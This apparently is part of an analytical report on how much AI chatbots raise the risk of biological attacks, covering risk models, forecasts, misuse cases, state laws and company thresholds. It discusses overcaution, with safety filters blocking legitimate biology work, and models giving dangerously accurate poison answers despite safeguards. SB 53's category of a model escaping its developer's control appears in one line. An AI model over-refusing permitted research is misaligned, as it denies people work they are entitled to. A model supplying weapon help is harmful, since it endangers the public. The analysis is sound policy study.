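| 4 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.73 |

With five steps, the trained person is the more likely source of an attack. If AI removed two of the steps, the novices would become about 14 times as likely a source as the trained person, although each novice would still fail 999 times in 1,000. Sandberg and Nelson's model uses a continuous range of ability instead of two groups, but it leads to a similar conclusion. The likely perpetrator of a biological event is highly capable, but as the number of necessary steps falls, the many less capable actors quickly become a more likely source than the few highly capable ones.

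Both the table and Sandberg and Nelson's main result depend on the steps being similarly hard. As Montague (2023) notes, they themselves recognised that one much harder step might overturn their conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat.

In March 2026, shortly after the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, critics argued that trials with novices measure the wrong group. People with some training know what to ask and can judge the answers, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If companies wait for a trial to show that novices have become dangerous, the same models may already have been helping trained people for years. The critics also noted that Aum Shinrikyo's programme had scientists with graduate degrees.

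The argument is convincing about timing, but uplift for trained people does not always add much risk. An expert who can already complete every stage gains little from a model except speed. People between novice and expert may gain the most, such as a chemist who knows most of what a project requires but is stuck on one part. A model that raised the chemist's chance of completing that part from 5% to 50% would make the whole project ten times as likely to succeed, while a novice would need similar help at several steps.

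Trained people are harder to study because they differ so much from one another. A researcher could control for this by giving each person two tasks of equal difficulty, one with a model and one without, in random order, and comparing that person's two results. But equally hard tasks are difficult to find, and people may learn things on the first task that help with the second.

### An estimate for lone attackers

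Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a chain model to estimate how AI might affect the risk of an individual or very small group engineering a virus to start an epidemic. He drew on past cases, interviews and forecasts. Righetti, also a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote the report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy.

He compared the present baseline with a future in which AI could act as both a laboratory coach and a planning coach. AI would count as a laboratory coach if, in a randomized trial, it enabled an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and as a planning coach if a panel of experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

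The table gives his rounded inputs for three groups, before and after AI reaches that threshold. The last column, added for this report, multiplies these inputs to give the number of capable people who would try in 1,000 years.

| Group | Number of people | Able to make a virus | Would try in a year, per million | Capable people who try, per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 9 → 18 |
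| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 6 → 132 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 2 → 40 |

Biologists with doctorates make up about half of the capable people who try before AI and less than a tenth afterwards, when most of the danger comes from people with a bachelor's degree. The example with three and five steps shows the same reversal. This suggests that considering only novices and experts leaves out the group that may matter most.

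After the later stages, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody took further precautions. He puts the number of deaths in an epidemic at about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the difference at roughly $100 billion. (The rounded inputs do not multiply out exactly to these totals, which come from simulations.)

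Both estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges for the yearly chance of 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI coach and 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the first range is higher than the central estimate in the second. Many of the unknowns, such as how many people want to start an epidemic, would raise or lower both estimates together, so the ranges can overlap even if AI is certain to increase the risk. Righetti is therefore less sure about the risk today than about whether AI would increase it.

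Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. This gives some support to Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had read his analysis first and may have kept their estimates close to his.

The estimate also applies only if models have a capability that no published trial has found. The Active Site trial, which used models from 2025, suggested that a gain of 10 percentage points was unlikely even for easier work with a harmless virus.

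### If an attack looks easier

Righetti assumes that people without doctorates would try twice as often once AI could coach them. Without that assumption, the total in the table's last column would rise from 17 to 104 instead of 190, so nearly half of the final figure comes from the increase in attempts.

Righetti's inputs also imply that a biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely to try to make a virus as someone with a science degree, and 30 times as likely as everyone else. This is consistent with Amodei's view that skilled people rarely want to do harm, because the figure covers only people who try, and people rarely attempt something they think is impossible. Many who would like to cause an epidemic may never have considered trying because they did not think they could.

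If that is the reason for the gap, a convincing chatbot could more than double the number of attempts. If graduates using AI tried as often as biologists with doctorates, the 132 in the table would become 660. Nobody knows how much their behaviour would change, and this may be the least certain number in the chain.

In a chain model, the false confidence that Batalis warned about increases the number of people who try without changing any pass rate. If 400 people tried instead of 200 in the first example, expected successes would double. In practice the increase would probably be smaller, since people who overestimate a chatbot are unlikely to be the most capable.

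AI could also draw people away from biology. Olvera reports in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that biosecurity practitioners see biological weapons as rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and a bomb or gun is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes it easier to plan attacks with other weapons too, so it may not change which weapon an attacker chooses. This is reassuring about people who want to win a war or frighten a government, but less so about the rare person who wants to kill as many people as possible and might be attracted by uncontrolled spread.

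Olvera also asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse viruses. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone and the other 40 to 70, which shows how weak some inputs to these models are. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether a long secret project would go unnoticed. If the lower estimate is right, trained people currently contribute very little to the risk, and an AI model that helped with that one step could matter a great deal.

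### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that estimate would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

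The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

Experts may not now believe the risk is 1.5%. Parry and colleagues began their survey later that year, after o3's result, and the median answer to a similar question was still 0.3%. Their 77 forecasters were a different group, so the surveys are not directly comparable, but a fivefold increase in concern would probably have shown. Experts may have found the test score more alarming when it was hypothetical than after it happened. The Active Site trial then gave novices the same model, and they gained little measurable benefit.

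Two other answers in the 2025 survey are hard to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI did well on a troubleshooting test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which is a far greater capability. The small sample may explain some of this. It is safer to treat these medians as a rough indication that the risk might rise several times over than to compare them with one another.

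Parry and colleagues' forecasters also disagreed a lot. Before they saw the trial's results, the middle half gave answers between 0.005% and 1%, or between one outbreak every 20,000 years and one per century. Among the 15 who had best predicted the trial, the median was 0.18% at first and 0.10% after they learned the results. The range of answers narrowed in the second survey, though some forecasters may simply have moved towards the others' answers.

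The forecasters' answers about future trials suggest how important they thought novices were. If half of the participants in a repeat trial succeeded instead of 5%, the median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.3%, a bit more than fourfold. In a chain model where all the risk came from novices like these, ten times as many capable people would mean ten times the risk. The fourfold rise fits a model in which novices account for a little over a third of the initial risk and the rest, such as laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, stays the same. The 0.7% forecast for a fivefold increase in success implies almost exactly a third. However, the forecasters may instead have expected later stages to stop many of the newly capable people.

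Experts in the 2025 survey thought precautions could remove most of the increase. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if the most advanced models were closed and had stronger protection against misuse, and if the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Screening is separate from chatbots and works by making another stage of the chain harder.

### Known cases

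Forecasts concern an event that has not happened, but people have already used chatbots before smaller attacks. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the person who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and avoiding the police.

The logs show that he looked for help, but not whether he needed it. The Justice Department's study showed that such material was easy to find long before chatbots. The chatbot may still have saved him time or led him to an option he would not have considered. To know whether it changed what he could do, investigators would have to compare each answer with what he already knew and what he did next.

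ASIS also describes an attack at a Finnish school in May 2025, in which a 16-year-old stabbed three girls after using a chatbot for months to refine a manifesto and a plan. A stabbing takes almost no technical knowledge, so the chatbot probably added little to the attacker's ability. But months of conversation could have helped keep the attacker interested in the plan. In a chain model, that would change the number of people who try and persist, which the trials of skill do not measure.

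Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, is a clearer example of technical help. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, cites a New York Times report that members asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a lot, and used the motorcycles in a successful attack. Pearl thinks a good book on motorcycle riding would probably have helped as much. That is quite likely, though it assumes the members would have thought to look for one and been able to get it. The practice may have been the hardest part either way.

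In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons. According to Pearl's summary, OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later read the conversations judged some of the answers dangerously accurate, and the instructions were simple enough for a high school student to follow.

This is evidence that ChatGPT gave some people accurate answers in ordinary use, despite its safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of uplift. The experts judged whether the answers were correct, not whether the users could have acted on them or found the information elsewhere. Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian summary, adds that people also put such questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that it was unclear whether they wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots' limits. Some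 of ChatGPT's users may also have been testing it. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create a new risk or only make existing information easier to find.

None of these cases shows that AI enabled an attack that would otherwise have been impossible. But that would be hard to prove even if it were true, since nobody can rerun an attack without the chatbot. Known cases are also a poor sample, because investigators can find chatbot use in logs but may find no evidence that an attacker learned the same thing from a library book.

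### Effects that reduce the risk

A chatbot can also make an attack less likely to succeed, because someone who follows its mistake instead of a sound manual is less likely to complete that stage. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a chatbot that wrote thousands of words of instructions about a pandemic virus, in which experts found technical errors. Bad advice may also have caused some of the AI group's failures on the DNA task in the Active Site trial.

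Relying on errors in AI answers to protect against misuse would be unwise, since every improvement in accuracy weakens that protection. It also works best against people who cannot recognise mistakes, who were less likely to succeed anyway.

A chatbot's refusals can cancel some or all of the uplift, but they rarely reduce the risk below what it was before AI, because the user can still go to a library or search the web. They can also hinder legitimate work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because that would get in the way of health researchers.

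Records of chatbot conversations could make an attack less likely than it would have been without AI. Someone who reads a book in a library usually leaves no trace of which pages they read. Search engines keep records too, but people may reveal more to a chatbot, because they explain what they are trying to do and ask for help when it goes wrong. If the company notices and alerts the police, they might stop an attacker who would have gone unnoticed in a library.

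In a chain model, monitoring works like an extra stage that some people fail. Suppose AI raises successes from 0.1 to 0.4 per decade, as in the first example, and everyone who tries uses a monitored chatbot. If monitoring leads the police to stop 30% of them, the figure falls to 0.28, still nearly three times what it was without AI. Monitoring would have to stop 75% of them to cancel the increase. If the chatbot gave no uplift, stopping even 10% would make society safer than it was without AI.

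These gains depend on someone acting on the records. In the cases the Journal reported, OpenAI closed the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and Herald Corp notes that no US law required it to. One user had reportedly mentioned wanting to kill their parents. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers cases to the police when it considers the danger credible and real. A person whose account is closed keeps whatever they have already learned and can still use a book or another company's chatbot.

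If a company reported all 300 people it flagged and three of them were serious, the police would also have to investigate 297 novelists, students and curious people. The company is more likely to identify the serious ones if it can see a user return to the same project for weeks, which is also when a chatbot is likely to be most useful to an attacker. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer avoids this monitoring.

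## How laws and company thresholds treat public information

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to decide when a model's help counts as dangerous, and few want to hold a developer responsible for repeating what anyone can read elsewhere. But "elsewhere" could mean a library, a search engine or another company's model, and whether a new model seems to add risk can depend on which of these it is compared with.

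### Four baselines for the same model

Suppose 1,000 beginners attempt a difficult boat repair with a new AI model, and 180 succeed. The table uses invented figures to show how much the model seems to add, depending on what the beginners would have used instead.

| Alternative to the new model | Successes with the alternative | Extra successes with the model | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
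| A library | 20 | 160 | 9 |
| The web without AI | 50 | 130 | 3.6 |
| The web with AI search summaries | 80 | 100 | 2.25 |
| A capable open-weight model | 150 | 30 | 1.2 |

The model is equally good in every row. A critic could say it makes success nine times as likely, its developer could say it adds 20%, and both would be right.

Comparing AI with libraries alone counts gains from search engines as gains from AI. A comparison with the web without AI, which Active Site and Zhang and colleagues used in their trials, better measures what AI as a whole has changed. But the ordinary web of 2026, with its AI summaries, more realistically represents what someone would use if one chatbot disappeared.

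A new release adds the least misuse risk when a capable open-weight model is already in circulation. Nobody can withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it, so it stays in the baseline permanently. As with libraries, though, public availability does not mean that everyone has the same access. A beginner may not be able to set up an open-weight model, and a company that hosts one for its customers can monitor what they do with it.

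### Small additions and a growing total

If the baseline moves with every release, the added risk can look small each time while the total keeps growing. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 0.1%, and each new model raises it by 15% from its level just before the release. After ten releases the chance would be 0.1% × 1.15¹⁰, or about 0.40%, which is four times the original risk. A regulator who assessed each release separately would have seen only a 15% increase each time.

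Defenders of the moving baseline reply that a decision about one release can prevent only the risk that release adds. Refusing the tenth model would lower the chance from 0.40% to 0.35% but would do nothing about the risk from the first nine, especially if some were open-weight.

The reply is correct about the tenth model, but each of the other nine developers could have said the same. A rule that covered all ten from the start might have prevented the whole increase. A rule for a whole industry therefore needs a fixed baseline, even though a moving one suits a decision about a single model.

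### The marginal-risk framework of 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought this kind of comparison into the policy debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks.) They proposed six steps for anyone who claims that open models increase misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
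2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second and fourth steps serve much the same purpose as 1a3orn's substitution test. The steps on defences go beyond that test, because a model can make an attack easier without increasing harm if defenders can respond with little effort.

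Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concluded that the research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models. They also thought people disagreed partly because studies had covered different steps of the framework.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on open-weight models, comparing their risks and benefits with those of closed models and existing technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it.

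Both documents concern models that are now old, so their conclusions about the evidence are of little use for judging the models of 2026. Their choice of baseline still matters, because comparing an open model with a closed one that gives similar help will show a smaller added risk than comparing the same model with a library.

### California's exclusion for public information

California chose a different baseline in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that it enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model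 in one of three ways:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes any risk from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". An analysis for the California Legislature lists this among several exemptions added by amendment.

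The last few words of the exclusion mean that California in effect compares each model with the web without AI, so the baseline does not rise every time a company releases a new model. A developer cannot argue that a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model would have given the same answer, because those are foundation models too. An AI search summary presumably doesn't count as a public source either. One gap is AI-written text on ordinary websites. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions online, a developer might argue that the website is now a public source, although a foundation model wrote the text.

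The exclusion affects what companies have to disclose, since SB 53 does not ban dangerous models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of their assessments of each new model. They must also report to the state, within 15 days, harm that results from a catastrophic risk. If the exclusion applies to a risk, a company would not have to cover it in its framework or report the resulting harm as harm from a catastrophic risk.

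#### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* contrasts such required controls with SB 53, which imposes only transparency requirements.

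SB 1047 also had an exclusion for public information, but its test emphasized access. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a model covered by the bill. A fact in an obscure journal might not qualify, because an ordinary person would not find it, while SB 53 would exclude it if the journal presented it in a form similar to the model's output. Smaller AI models could also count as public sources under SB 1047, since the bill did not cover them.

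The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have attributed harm caused by an attacker to a developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the attack was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Under this causation test, a developer could have argued that the attacker would have managed equally well with a book.

ARI, an American advocacy group, preferred the New York bill in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it required companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, so ARI's comparison does not describe the final law.

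#### Whether scattered facts count as "similar form"

SB 53 does not define "substantially similar form". The lack of a definition matters most when a model combines public facts from many sources into instructions.

Nora's boat is a harmless example. Her manual already gives the oil ratio, so a chatbot that repeats it provides it in a clearly similar form. But no public source contains the diagnosis of her damaged hoses, even though every fact behind it is public.

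The exclusion's wording fits a narrow reading better than a broad one. A developer could argue that it covers both answers, since the user could have read all the information elsewhere. But the word "form" would add little if only the content mattered, and the law refers to "a source" rather than to public sources in general. The reference to "a source" is weaker evidence, because California's codes generally treat a singular word as including the plural. The exclusion also applies only to information, while the law is aimed at expert-level assistance. A model that adapts a plan to someone's equipment and helps correct its failures gives help that no web page offers.

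Even on this reading, some cases would be hard. A review article or an old manual may already gather most of the same facts, and a source can be "substantially similar" without being identical. An assessor would have to search for such a source to show that none exists, and a failed search might only mean that the assessor searched badly.

### OpenAI's fixed baseline

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines "counterfactual" as compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

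OpenAI's 2021 baseline excludes ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, and everything that followed, including AI search summaries and today's open-weight models. Because OpenAI compares each model with the same year, the comparison captures the total increase in risk even if each new model adds only a little. Testing against this baseline will become harder, because although researchers can block AI tools in a trial, they cannot easily restore the web of 2021 or find participants who have never learned anything from a chatbot.

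OpenAI also explains in the framework why it does not treat public information as harmless. It closely tracks a type of risk only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not achieve it with older tools at the same scale and cost. A model that only made a known attack much cheaper could therefore meet this requirement.

OpenAI left nuclear weapons out of its closely tracked categories, partly because of the physical obstacles 1a3orn had pointed to. It also said that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

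OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, gives more detail about what counts as public. A model in the lowest tier offers little advantage over public information or search engines, or gives experts minor help. Examples include gathering public information "within distinct domains", giving step-by-step guidance and solving common problems. The next tier repeats the 2021 baseline. Its example is help that resembles talking to an expert and would be hard for a non-specialist to get from the open internet or manuals.

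OpenAI doesn't consider gathering public facts from a single field enough to reach the higher tier. The examples don't show how it would classify a model that combines information from several fields, as in Nora's diagnosis. They also place step-by-step guidance in the lowest tier, although a beginner may find it much more useful than the sources behind it. The blogger ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold for biology was unclear. The threshold depends heavily on the word "meaningful", which OpenAI doesn't quantify.

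The *Preparedness Framework* also uses a moving baseline to let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but a careless competitor would still raise the baseline risk against which OpenAI judges the change.

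OpenAI may change this wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, though in October Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still referred to the April 2025 version.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches one of them, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, even if the weapons are not new.

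The definition does not specify a baseline for "significantly help." Anthropic's trials have used internet access as the baseline, but a model could help significantly compared with the web of 2021 and much less compared with a search engine that already includes AI. If the internet-only group gets better tools every year, measured uplift could shrink even if new models are just as dangerous.

The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. This compares the model with a person, as the SecureBio researcher wanted in the debate over 1a3orn's essay. Arguing that the information is already in textbooks is a poor defence here, because Anthropic treats scarce expertise as the main barrier, and a well-funded team already has the textbooks.

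### Findings and precautions

OpenAI and Anthropic often treat a model as having crossed a threshold before they know whether it has. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (July 2025) treats the product as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5 System Card* applies the same treatment to the reasoning version of GPT-5, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in that family.

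OpenAI went further with GPT-Rosalind, its line of models for biologists. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* reports that the model's test results met the High threshold but fell below Critical, the level for models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the work without human intervention. This is closer to a finding that the model reached High, but it rests on test results, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that passing such tests does not establish that a model has reached the threshold.

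OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026 and classed it as High too. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it scored 78.3% on a test of risky biological knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The score rose to 85% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. With that adjustment, the model passed the mark on three of four tests.

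Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it found it hard to be fully sure whether the model had them. It cited specific information that could save even experts substantial time, and the model's ability to combine knowledge from different fields. It judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but thought the model could increase a well-resourced expert team's chances of success. It later reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 on both thresholds.

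Companies apply the same safeguards whether they have found that a model meets a threshold or are treating it that way as a precaution. OpenAI requires protection against theft and misuse before it releases a High model, and its framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic uses automatic filters, rewards for people who find weaknesses in them, and security against model theft.

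Adopting safeguards early makes sense when waiting for proof could be dangerous, but it can also weaken the incentive to find out what a model adds to public information. Anthropic acknowledges that when it already has suitable safeguards, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold. It may therefore decide on safeguards without measuring how the model compares with a library.

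### The cost to biologists

Safeguards also affect people with good reasons to ask about biology. Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that restrict advanced biological research. When a filter triggers in the company's apps, an older Claude model answers instead. Developers who use the model in their own software get a refusal unless they arrange an alternative. Anthropic says it prioritized broad, robust coverage so it could launch sooner and planned to make the filters more precise afterwards, which meant accepting that they would sometimes block harmless work.

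Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, writes that Anthropic's limits have frustrated many legitimate researchers and hobbyists. Her example is SpliceCraft, a tool for designing small pieces of DNA, which can no longer use one of the most advanced models. The example shows that the limits have hindered some legitimate work, but she does not estimate how many projects they have affected or how much work has been lost.

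Sørensen's larger objection is that such limits may restrict the wrong people. Scientists ask every day how to purify a protein or keep a sample stable, and a trained attacker could ask the same questions without mentioning a weapon. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker would also stop the scientists. She draws on a 2026 Danish threat assessment, which found that AI offers limited advantages to people without professional training but significant ones to competent actors. She wants more attention to checks along the whole path to a weapon, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

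Companies could turn away fewer legitimate users by answering questions that textbooks already answer in a usable form, since refusing them prevents little misuse. This would help students more than researchers, because working biologists often want a model to combine papers or explain a failed experiment, and those are also the tasks where a model adds the most to what a library offers.

OpenAI varies access to sensitive information by model. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, with different limits on what it will answer. On the test of risky biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and Astra refused 29.2%. The difference gives a rough idea of how much help ordinary users lose on sensitive subjects, but not of how many refused questions a legitimate researcher would need to ask.

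To get the more permissive model, an organisation must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and proper control over who can log in. Qualified staff must review the model's results before relying on them for experiments or publications. A pharmaceutical company can meet those conditions fairly easily, but a hobbyist working alone has no organisation to apply through.
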